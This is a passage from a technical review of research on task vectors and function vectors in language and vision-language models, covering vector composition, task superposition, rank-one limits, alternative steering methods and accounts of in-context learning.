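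The preprint gives a good reason not to judge a vector by whether the answer can be decoded with the logit lens, but it is much weaker evidence that steering works through states from which no method could recover the answer. The late-layer experiments on function vectors suggest that a vector can also work before any answer exists.

### One representation or several

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a function vector, a(f, φ), depends on both the function f and the format φ. This fits the evidence better than a single vector for each task. However, vectors that point in different directions don't necessarily have different effects. In Nadaf's experiments, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer accuracy beyond what the task explained.

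Calling a function vector "the model's representation of the task" is therefore too strong. More accurately, it represents the task as a particular kind of prompt presents it, although the model can often use it in other prompts too. Concept vectors are more abstract, but they fit the description no better because they can't trigger a task by themselves. A representation common to different prompt forms may still exist in a form that these methods miss, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. It could be spread over many heads, or lie in the feed-forward outputs that function vectors leave out.

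## Composing task vectors, and where a single vector fails

Changing the template can weaken a function vector. Even in a familiar template, a single vector fails on some tasks because they combine two steps, need a long answer or apply different rules to different inputs. If vectors could be combined reliably, researchers could handle at least the two-step tasks by building new vectors from existing ones.

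### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Todd and colleagues tested this on lists of words. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the answer is "Italy" in the First-Copy task, "Rome" in First-Capital, "France" in Last-Copy and "Paris" in Last-Capital. They extracted function vectors for the first three tasks and combined them into a vector for the fourth:

v\*(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy)

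The formula is exact if every vector is the sum of a part s that selects an item and a part t that transforms it. The right-hand side then becomes

(s_last + t_copy) + (s_first + t_capital) − (s_first + t_copy) = s_last + t_capital

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight two-step tasks over all queries, including those the model can't answer. The extracted vector comes directly from prompts for the two-step task. Both kinds of vector act on prompts with no demonstrations.

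| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product-company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Present-past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular-plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English-French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

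The composed vector beats ten demonstrations on three tasks, but on French it reaches only 6%, compared with 45% for the demonstrations. The vectors have some advantage in this comparison because each one averages over many ten-example prompts. The extracted vector has the same advantage but reaches only 15% on capitals. GPT-J may represent "name the capital" more clearly when the country comes first in the list.

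On capitals, composition produced a useful vector, but its accuracy clearly differed from that of the vector extracted from GPT-J on Last-Capital prompts. The two vectors are therefore not identical, as they would be if the two parts simply added up.

Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms. This would explain why composition works, but not why it fails on French. Composition seems to depend partly on how well the vector for the single-word task works. On single words, the vectors for capitals and capitalization were the most accurate of the six main tasks, and both tasks compose well. The other four vectors were much weaker, and their composed versions reach at most 29%. Yet the French and plural vectors were almost equally accurate on single words, while their composed versions differed widely in accuracy. For French, selection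 and translation may interact in a way that adding vectors doesn't capture.

### Negation

Understanding "I do not call customer service often" requires finding the negation cue ("not") and its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted a separate vector for each step from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. They were studying systematicity, the property that someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat".

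On sentences the models handled correctly with ten demonstrations, vectors for finding the cue reproduced up to about 90% of the answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for scope reproduced between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the output format. Whole-state task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced, did better on scope than function vectors.

A vector could succeed on cues merely by promoting "not", since always answering "not" would be right 64.7% of the time, slightly more often than either model with ten demonstrations. On scope, vectors did poorly even when the model had to give only the last word of the scope, so the length of the answers doesn't fully explain the failure. But the models had hardly learned that version from demonstrations either. They scored 25% and 33%, while always giving the sentence's last word would score 57%.

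Yanaka and Yamamoto never added the two vectors together. Their results suggest that one of the parts needed for composition is missing or weak, but don't show whether good parts would combine.

### Several tasks at once

A prompt can also mix demonstrations of different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one set, the tasks were to give a country's capital, its continent or its name in capital letters. In every set, each model typically assigned noticeable probability to the right answers for at least two tasks. The researchers call this task superposition.

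The models divided the probability unevenly. GPT-3.5 strongly preferred capitals, for example, and all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word when other examples asked for the first. Among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally matched the mixture of examples more closely.

Superposition doesn't require training on mixed prompts. A small GPT-2 model learned to retrieve one character from a string of eight, with the position fixed within each training prompt. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples for two positions, the model gave each answer a probability of about one half.

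They then looked at task vectors in Llama-3 8B. In a two-dimensional projection, vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly where the proportions of examples would put them. The projection used axes chosen to separate the tasks, so it could hide other differences. As a causal test, the researchers patched in a weighted average of two task vectors:

V = λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

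Averaging the vectors also made both answers likely, but it gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than a mixed prompt did, and the probabilities of the two answers followed λ less closely. Averaging therefore accounts for only part of the mixed prompt's effect.

Superposition is different from composition. A model that gives "Paris" and "Europe" similar probabilities is performing two tasks at once, not applying one to the result of the other. With ordinary decoding, the model tends to continue with only one of the tasks after the first token.

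### The rank-one argument

Dong and colleagues conjecture that an injected task vector acts like one combined demonstration. If so, single task vectors have a mathematical limit, which they derive in a simplified transformer that learns y = Wx from examples, where W is a different random matrix in each prompt.

With n demonstrations, the best single attention layer of this kind estimates W, up to a constant, as

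W′ = Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

and predicts W′x for a query x. If one combined demonstration (x̄, ȳ) replaces the rest, the estimate becomes W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ, and the prediction is

W′x = (x̄ · x) ȳ

Every prediction is now a multiple of ȳ, and the query determines only its length and sign. A matrix whose outputs all lie on one line has rank one.

The derivation assumes attention without the softmax, no feed-forward layers, normally distributed inputs, separate coordinates for x and y, and weight matrices restricted to a particular block structure. Under these assumptions, Dong and colleagues show that the training loss has critical points at which the arrow tokens hold weighted sums of the demonstrations. They don't prove that training always reaches these points.

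Their formal result about failure is that a rank-one matrix W can swap two non-zero vectors x and y, so that y = Wx and x = Wy, only if x = y or x = −y. Both vectors are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line through the origin and y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1.

The smallest example swaps "a" and "A". Let a = (1, 0) and A = (0, 1). With both demonstrations, a → A and A → a, the estimate is

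W′ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

which swaps the two correctly. Now combine the demonstrations with weights 0.8 and 0.2, so that x̄ = (0.8, 0.2) and ȳ = (0.2, 0.8). For "a" the prediction is 0.8ȳ = (0.16, 0.64), which is closer to "A", as it should be. For "A" it is 0.2ȳ = (0.04, 0.16), which is also closer to "A" and therefore wrong. The combined demonstration performs the task in one direction only.

Dong and colleagues tested such two-way tasks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using prompts like "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations or with a task vector extracted from them.

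| Task pair | Vector, first direction | Vector, reverse direction | Vector, both mixed | Demonstrations, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase-uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English-French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English-Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Present-gerund | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Present-past | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Singular-plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |

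Swapping case is the vector's clearest failure. With demonstrations, the model solves the task perfectly, but with the vector it usually produces the right letter and confuses upper and lower case. The other rows are harder to interpret because the model often fails with demonstrations too, but the vector still scores at least 19 points lower on each. The vector does much better on copying letters (98%) and on antonyms (73%), which Dong and colleagues match to the two exceptions, x = y and x = −y.

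The rank-one argument doesn't explain these failures well because, taken literally, it also rules out tasks that task vectors can do. If all predictions lie on one line, at most two words can be the best match for any prediction, one for each direction along the line. Yet task vectors can uppercase or copy 26 letters, and each of these tasks needs 26 different answers. The exceptions in the proof cover only a single pair of vectors, so they can't account for a whole alphabet. A language model already knows which letters and words go together, whereas the simplified transformer has to learn W from the prompt.

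Another explanation is that the vector retains the direction of the case change required by the query in its source prompt. If that query was lowercase, the vector might encode "make uppercase" and fail on half of the new queries. Comparing vectors extracted with lowercase and uppercase queries would test this.

Dong and colleagues' remedy also gives the theory only modest support. They replaced the state at every arrow in a few-shot prompt with a separate task vector, which should supply several combined demonstrations instead of one. On two-way tasks in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy with one visible demonstration was 44.8% without vectors, 60.4% with one vector and 61.8% with a vector at each arrow. With four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5%, respectively.

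### Long answers

Xiong and colleagues found that task vectors and function vectors both did poorly at reversing a sequence. Part of the reason is that reversal depends on the demonstrations' effect at several kinds of token. They reproduced that effect in Qwen3-4B at different sets of positions, using a method they call a task operator. For translation, changing only the fixed formatting tokens of the query prompt gave 67% accuracy, the same as changing every position. For reversal, the formatting tokens alone gave 8%. Adding the tokens of the generated answer gave 9%, adding the tokens of the input sequence instead gave 18%, and using all three gave 39%.

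A vector inserted at one token misses most of these positions. It also makes the same change for every input, but the correct next token in a reversed sequence depends on both the sequence and how much of it the model has already written.

### What the alternatives add

Researchers have extended single vectors in four main ways.

| Method | Change to the model's state | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
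| In-context vectors | Adds one fixed vector per layer | Every position |
| Implicit in-context learning | Adds average attention and feed-forward outputs, with learned scales | Every layer and position |
| Linear task vector | Adds a fitted matrix times the query's own state | Last layer, final token |
| Task operator | Rescales each head's output and adds a vector to it | Every layer and position |

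In-context vectors, which Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, use the main directions of variation in the hidden states of the demonstrations. They intervene across the whole model, but the intervention still doesn't depend on the query.

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) run each demonstration through the model separately and average the attention and feed-forward outputs at its last token, layer by layer. For a new query, they add these averages to the query's outputs, in proportions set by four learned numbers per layer, or 128 in total for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Learning these numbers takes one or two minutes on a single GPU and needs no data beyond the demonstrations.

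On nine classification datasets, this method averaged 75.1% accuracy in that model, close to the 76.4% for ordinary few-shot prompting. A task vector reached 66.2%, an adapted version of in-context vectors 64.4%, and the model without demonstrations 58.1%. The learned scales seem to matter a lot. When Kwon and colleagues later used the method with default scales on eight datasets, it added only one to three points to zero-shot accuracy in two other Llama models.

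Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, start from the idea that a vector should reproduce the model's probabilities, not just its top answer. They measure the gap as

d_NTP = E_x[ D_KL(P_demonstrations ‖ P_vector) ]

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and E_x averages over queries. Across four existing methods, a smaller gap was associated with higher accuracy. This is partly expected, because demonstrations give high accuracy on these datasets, so any method that closely imitates their effect will too. The measure is still useful because it doesn't need correct labels.

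To reduce the gap, Kwon and colleagues run 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations and fit a matrix W that predicts the difference between each query's two final-layer states. The "linear task vector" for a new query is Wh, where h is the query's final-layer state without demonstrations. The name is misleading because the method stores a matrix of about 17 million numbers for Llama 3.1 8B and produces a different vector for each query.

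It averaged 79.5% on Llama-2-13B, 9.2 points above the best earlier vector, and 75.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, 4.7 points above. Few-shot prompting reached about 83% on both. On Llama 3.1 8B, fitting takes 43 seconds, after which each query takes 0.023 seconds, compared with 0.224 seconds with demonstrations. The time saved makes up for the fitting time after about 210 queries.

The matrix acts after the last layer, so it can't trigger further processing the way a function vector does. It adjusts the output, which suits classification with a fixed set of labels. On linear regression, its mean squared error was 5.13, slightly lower than the 5.23 for function vectors but higher than the 3.97 for demonstrations.

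Task operators come from an identity about attention. Suppose a head gives a share w of its attention to tokens outside the demonstrations. Its output is then

u = wu′ + b

where u′ is what the head would write if it couldn't attend to the demonstrations, and b is what it collects from them. If 70% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, u′ = (2, 0) and b = (0.7, 1.4), the output is 0.3 × (2, 0) + (0.7, 1.4) = (1.3, 1.4). Adding b alone would give (2.7, 1.4), because it leaves the head's original output at full strength.

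The identity is exact for any one prompt. The approximation comes from averaging w and b over prompts and reusing them on new queries. The table compares the result with the better of the task vector and the function vector.

| Model and task | Zero-shot | Better single vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reverse | 0% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, deduplicate | 0% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
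| Qwen3-8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 59% | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths (MATH500) | 19% | 26% | 51% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse | 0% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deduplicate | 0% | 2% | 28% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 38% | 42% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths (MATH500) | 28% | 28% | 25% | 29% |

The gains are largest where a single vector does worst. In the last row, demonstrations hardly help, so there is little for any method to reproduce. Each new query takes about as much compute as zero-shot prompting, but the operator needs a scale and a vector for every head at each formatting position, plus shared sets for the input and the generated answer. The operator can also perform worse when a single prompt contains many demonstrations, apparently because w approaches zero. Averaging operators from separate batches of eight demonstrations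 avoids this.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that scaling is essential. In Qwen3-4B, they applied the operator only at the formatting tokens and removed either the scaling or the added vector, refitting the part that remained. In both cases, accuracy fell to zero, from 67% on translation and 100% on uppercasing. Yet an ordinary function vector, which involves no scaling, reached 95% on uppercasing in the same model. Scaling may therefore be necessary when an intervention changes every head in every layer, but not when it adds the outputs of a few selected heads.

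## Task vectors in vision-language and image models

The demonstrations discussed so far all pair text with text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so its demonstrations can pair an image with a word, such as a picture of the Greek flag with "Athens". For a model that outputs images, a demonstration can pair a photograph with an edited version, or with a segmentation map that marks which pixels belong to the main object.

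### One task as text, images or an instruction

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) uses six tasks, each written in matching forms as text examples, image examples and an instruction. For naming capitals, a text example pairs "Greece" with "Athens", an image example replaces the country's name with a picture, and the instruction is "The capital city of the country:". The other five tasks are to give a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for an animal's young, a food's colour and a food's flavour.

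They gave a model five examples in a question-and-answer template and stored the state at the last colon before an answer. They then ran the model on a new image alone and replaced the state at the same layer and colon with the stored one, as Hendel and colleagues did with text. They chose the layer using 30 validation items per task and tested on 100 others.

The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 each attach an image encoder to an existing language model, while Mantis-Fuyu comes from a single network trained on images and text from the start. The table shows average accuracy on image queries. LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples, so two of its cells are empty.

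| Source of the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (image alone) | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

Text examples in the prompt hardly help with an image query, since repeating the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. The models often describe the image or repeat the input instead of doing the task. The task vector from text examples does much better, although in text-only experiments a task vector is usually somewhat less accurate than the full prompt. The text part of the mixed prompt should already contain a similar state at its colons, but the model apparently doesn't use that state after the image unless the patch forces it to.

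Text examples in the prompt don't always fail. Luo and colleagues also tested three questions from a visual question-answering dataset, such as "What color is the man's shirt?", using long descriptions of images as the text inputs. Idefics2 scored 63% with the text examples in the prompt and 69% with the vector. A detailed description may be easier to connect to a picture than a single word like "Greece".

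On the six main tasks, the vector from text examples also scores higher on average than image examples in the prompt. In Idefics2, this lead depends on one task, the names of young animals, where the vector scores 62% and the image examples score 12%. Without that task, the averages are 48% for the vector and 49% for the image examples.

Text examples also give better vectors than image examples for text queries, with scores of 65% and 42% in Idefics2. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples add a recognition step, so a model that can't identify a flag learns little from seeing it next to a capital.

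Instructions can also produce task vectors. When scoring ignored case, instruction vectors in Idefics2 matched vectors from five text examples, and averaging the two kinds improved accuracy by 18%. But the match may depend on this lenient scoring, because instruction vectors averaged 39% in a separate test of robustness to typos, compared with 51% for text examples in the main results.

An instruction vector can also override a question already in the prompt. Given two conflicting questions about an image, the model attempted the new one in 36% of cases with the vector and 9% with the instruction in the system prompt. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they were correct, including outputs that addressed both questions.

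### From a language model to its vision-language descendant

LLaVA-v1.5 builds on the language model Vicuna, and Idefics2 on Mistral. Luo and colleagues gave each pair of models the same text examples and compared the resulting vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched tasks.

They then patched the language model's vector into the vision-language model built from it and tested it on image queries. Accuracy was 37% in LLaVA-v1.5 and 52% in Idefics2, slightly higher than with each model's own vectors. A task representation from a model trained only on text can therefore work on images, once further training has connected image inputs to that model.

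### What the final colon encodes at each layer

Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the last colon in every layer of Idefics2. In roughly the first half of the layers, the state decodes to a token that the model associates with the colon. Over the next 40%, it decodes to a summary of the task, such as "headquarters" (for the capitals task), "currency" or "species". The answer appears only in the last 10%. The order is the same whether the examples are text or images.

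The boundaries between these phases are approximate. Luo and colleagues drew them by comparing the probabilities of three tokens chosen in advance, one each for the input, the task and the answer. One of the three will usually be more probable than the other two, even if the state mostly decodes to something else. The most probable tokens across the whole vocabulary support the task phase for capitals, currencies and species, but less so for flavours, where text examples give "flavor" and "taste" while image examples give "yes", "none" and "anger".

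In a two-dimensional projection, the middle-layer vectors group by task, while the states of the example inputs group by modality (text or image). Luo and colleagues conclude that the task representation is invariant to modality and format. Their accuracy results support the weaker claim that vectors from one form can be used in another. Image examples work less well than text examples, which would not happen if the vectors were the same. All three forms also ask for the same kind of answer, so they differ less than the open-ended and multiple-choice prompts that gave nearly orthogonal function vectors in text-only models.

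### Models that complete an image

*Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (2022) introduced a way to give demonstrations to a model that has no text output. A two-by-two grid contains an example input, its output and a new input, and the model, MAE-VQGAN, fills in the missing quarter. It scored 2 to 7% on segmentation after training on ordinary photographs and 24 to 30% after training on figures from computer vision papers, presumably because these often show inputs beside outputs. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area.

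In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for task vectors in MAE-VQGAN. In a text model, the obvious place to look is the last token before the answer, but MAE-VQGAN has no such token because it predicts all the missing patches at once. Its encoder processes the visible patches, and its decoder then processes them together with placeholders for the missing ones. Information about the task could be at many positions in the encoder or decoder.

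They first scored each position i, meaning one head's output h_i at one token, by how much it varies between tasks compared with within them:

ρ(i) = Σ_e Var_all(h_i[e]) / [(1/n) Σ_t Σ_e Var_t(h_i[e])]

Here e runs over the vector's dimensions, t runs over the n tasks, and "all" means prompts for every task are pooled. With equal numbers of prompts per task, this ratio can't fall below 1, because the pooled variance includes the variance within tasks. The reported scores are as low as 0.02, so the numerator was probably the variance between the task averages.

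Outputs of high-scoring heads cluster clearly by task, but the score can reflect irrelevant differences, such as segmentation maps having fewer colours than photographs. On segmentation, patching the task averages directly into the highest-scoring positions worked no better than patching them into random positions (0.15 against 0.17).

To find positions that affect the output, Hojel and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from trial and error. Each position has a probability of being patched, σ(θ_i). The algorithm does the following:

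1. Sample a set z of positions according to these probabilities.
2. Replace the outputs at those positions with their averages for the task, and run the model on a new image with no demonstration.
3. Measure the loss against the correct output image, and make sets with a low loss more likely.

The gradient that guides step 3 is

∇L(θ) = E_z[ L(z) ∇ log p_θ(z) ]

where p_θ(z) is the probability of sampling z. Unlike causal mediation, this tests many positions together. To reduce the search, the researchers grouped tokens by quarter of the grid. They still needed 320 runs per step for 600 steps, or 192,000 runs per task, about as many as the whole search for function vector heads in GPT-J.

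In the table, higher is better for segmentation, and lower is better for the other tasks, which use mean squared error.

| Method | Segmentation | Brightening dark images | Colouring | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Task vectors, positions chosen per task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| Task vectors, same positions for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
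| Positions chosen by causal mediation | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |

The gain on segmentation is smaller than the variation between the four parts of the dataset. The other gains are clearer, but the comparison favours the vectors. The vectors are averaged over 100 prompts, and the search minimizes error on ten images with known outputs, whereas the ordinary prompt contains one demonstration. Minimizing squared error can also reward blurry images, and Hojel and colleagues noticed some muted results.

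Patching only the decoder gave segmentation scores of 0.29 to 0.34, nearly as high as patching both the encoder and decoder, while patching only the encoder gave 0.09 to 0.14. The decoder therefore seems to account for most of the effect, although Hojel and colleagues describe the task vectors as distributed across the network. Replacing a head's output at every token, instead of only selected ones, lowered the segmentation score to about 0.25, perhaps because it also erased information about the new image.

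The joint search also helps in a text model. On Llama 2 7B, it raised zero-shot accuracy on the capitals task to 95%, the same as with ten demonstrations, while function vectors reached 83%. This supports the concern that patching one head at a time misses useful combinations.

### Compressing hundreds of image examples

An image takes up far more of a prompt than a word does. In Qwen-VL, each image uses 256 tokens, so 32 images would fill its 8,192-token context. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) avoid this limit by spreading the examples over many runs of the model.

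For question answering, the researchers ran 100 prompts with four examples each and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then used REINFORCE and another 100 examples to choose which heads to patch. For each new query, they replaced those heads' outputs with the averages. The next table compares the results with ordinary prompting on VizWiz and OK-VQA. VizWiz contains questions by visually impaired people about their own photographs, and OK-VQA contains questions that require outside knowledge.

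| Model | VizWiz, no examples | VizWiz, eight examples | VizWiz, vector | OK-VQA, no examples | OK-VQA, eight examples | OK-VQA, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 35.2% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| Idefics2 | 31.3% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| VILA-1.5 | 28.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| Mantis-LLaMA3 | 36.3% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

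The vector helps much more on VizWiz than on OK-VQA, where three of the four models gain less than a point compared with using eight examples. That is a small gain from 500 examples, but a vector can't add outside knowledge that the model lacks.

On VizWiz, an adapted function vector scored only 36.4% in Qwen-VL, barely above the score with no examples. Huang and colleagues think their method does better because it computes the averages and chooses the heads in separate steps. The second step also optimizes directly for correct answers, which could explain part of the gain. But accuracy improved when they averaged over more examples, up to about 1,000, so the search for heads isn't the only cause.

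They also tested whether a vector transfers to unseen classes by having the model compare a new photograph of a flower or bird with two labelled ones. The vector raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 55.0% to 78.1% on flowers and from 56.5% to 80.0% on birds. The other three models already scored above 80% and gained between 1 and 6 points. Since the vector came from other species, it probably helped Qwen-VL with the comparison task rather than with the particular classes.

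Averaging hundreds of examples also limits the influence of any one of them. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) builds on this to limit what the task vector can reveal about any single example.

### Learning the vectors for visual question answering

Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, train the vectors instead of extracting them. Their method adds one vector v_ℓ per layer, scaled by a learned number α_ℓ:

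h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α_ℓ v_ℓ

The model's weights stay fixed. For each training question, the researchers run the model with 32 random demonstrations and train the vectors to reproduce its output probabilities without them. A second term rewards the correct answer:

L = D_KL(P_demonstrations ‖ P_vectors) − λ log P_vectors(correct answer)

They trained about 131,000 numbers on 8,000 question-answer pairs from each dataset and tested them in IDEFICS-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model.

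| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3% | 30.5% |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2% | 48.5% |
| Extracted task vector | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| Extracted function vector | 30.2% | 31.0% |
| Learned vectors, imitation only | 54.8% | 46.9% |
| Learned vectors, correct answers only | 41.6% | 44.0% |
| Learned vectors, both | 58.5% | 50.1% |

Vectors trained by imitation alone recover nearly all of the accuracy that the demonstrations give. They exceed that accuracy only when training also uses the correct answers, so the extra accuracy isn't evidence that they compress the demonstrations better than the model does. A query with the vectors takes about 1/25 as much computation as a query with 32 demonstrations.

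Peng and colleagues argue that extracted vectors fail because visual question answering combines many tasks, such as counting and naming objects. The extracted task vector does seem to capture one common pattern, yes-or-no answers. It decodes to "No" and "Yes", and it made the model answer yes or no to 111 questions that called for something else, compared with 5 without a vector.

The learned vectors are also the same for every question, so the variety of tasks can't be the whole explanation. Each query already contains its question, so demonstrations may mainly teach the model to give a short answer in the right form. The learned vectors decode to words like "Question", "Short" and "answer", and they reduced meaningless answers to open-ended questions from 257 to 2.

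### Heads in newer vision-language models

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied Todd and colleagues' causal mediation to Qwen3-VL-4B and the older OpenFlamingo-4B. Each demonstration shows an image, names one object in it and gives a second object with a particular relation to the first, such as being above it. In the corrupted prompts, this relation varies. A few heads, mostly in middle layers, score highest, as in text models. Fu and colleagues built each relation's vector from the ten heads that scored highest for that relation.

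The extracted vectors are hard to evaluate because the models barely learn the task from demonstrations. On the synthetic images, Qwen3-VL scored 26.8% with four demonstrations, while choosing at random among the five objects not named in the query would score 20%. On images of new objects, the extracted vector scored 23.3% and four demonstrations scored 21.3%.

Fu and colleagues then trained the vector on 1,000 examples, with the model's weights fixed, and accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2%. Qwen3-VL can evidently find the right object when it receives a suitable signal, but demonstrations don't produce that signal reliably. The trained vector provides little evidence about which heads would normally supply the signal.

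The vectors for "above", "below", "left" and "right" can also be combined to handle diagonal relations. Each vector's weight depends on how probable it makes the correct answer to a single example. Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% with the combined vector, compared with 28.7% with four demonstrations. The gain probably depends on training the four original vectors first, since one that large would be surprising if they were used as extracted.

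*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) looked at other kinds of attention head, which it identified by cognitive function in the Qwen, Intern and Gemma families. Heads for visual functions attend mostly to image tokens, heads for recalling knowledge attend mostly to text, and some heads attend to both.

Yiran Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on synthetic classes in one modality, then added a second. After training on 8,192 classes in the first modality, the models needed only about 256 in the second to learn from mixed examples. The models did this by extending an existing induction circuit, which finds a matching example and copies its label.

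In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the previous-token and induction heads largely overlap with those of the language model it is built on, and removing them lowers few-shot accuracy. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that task vectors persist after vision is added. But in the synthetic tasks, at least one example always shares the query's class, so the model can answer correctly by copying that example's label.

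## Task retrieval or implicit optimization: what the heads say about in-context learning

Adding a function vector can make a model name countries' capitals without any demonstrations. This suggests that the model learns tasks in pretraining and uses demonstrations only to identify which one to perform, which is the retrieval account. On the rival account, implicit optimization, the model fits a new function to the demonstrations as it processes the prompt, much as training would, but without changing its weights.

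According to Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Xie and colleagues (2021) explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model maps the demonstrations to a task it learned in pretraining. In its simplest form, the idea is

P(y | x, D) = Σ_t P(t | D) P(y | x, t)

where D is the set of demonstrations, x is the query, y is a possible answer, and t runs over the tasks the model knows. P(t | D) is higher for tasks that make the demonstrated outputs more likely. For a model that knows only "name the capital" and "name the largest city", the pair "France → Paris" fits both tasks, but "Australia → Canberra" leaves little doubt.

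The two accounts differ most clearly on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose pretraining has taught a model only the functions y = 2x and y = 4x, and the demonstrations follow y = 5x. Retrieval can only combine the known functions, so for positive x its average prediction can't exceed 4x. A model that fits a function to the demonstrations could reach 5x.

Random labels should also have different effects under the two accounts. A function fitted to random pairs would be useless, but a model might still recognize a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) cites work by Min and colleagues (2022), Pan and colleagues (2023) and others in which models kept some accuracy after the labels were scrambled, which favours retrieval. But models also kept some accuracy when arbitrary tokens replaced the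 labels, such as "0" for "negative". Pretraining can't have taught a model that "0" means "negative" in a particular prompt, so the model must learn at least that mapping from the demonstrations.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, and a transformer can imitate a step of it within a forward pass. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed this for a linear model y = Wx and N demonstrations (x_i, y_i). The squared-error loss is

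L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

and one gradient step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ_i (Wx_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a query x after this step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ_i (x_i · x) y_i

An attention head without the softmax can compute this sum. Its keys are the inputs x_i and its query vector is x, so their dot products are the attention weights. Its values are the outputs y_i, and its output matrix multiplies the result by η/N.

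For example, take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query x = 3 and η = 0.4. The attention weights are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the weighted sum of the outputs is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, the correct answer for y = 2x. With a smaller learning rate of 0.1, the prediction would be 1.5, which moves toward 6 but falls short.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer of this kind on random regression problems. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction. Its error matched that of one gradient step, and both got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was less close with the softmax and normalization of a standard transformer.

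The construction needs x_i and y_i in the same token, but a prompt usually puts them in separate ones. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, its error matched that of one gradient step, not two. The first layer had apparently learned to copy information between neighbouring tokens so that the second could do the fitting. Token induction starts with a similar copying step.

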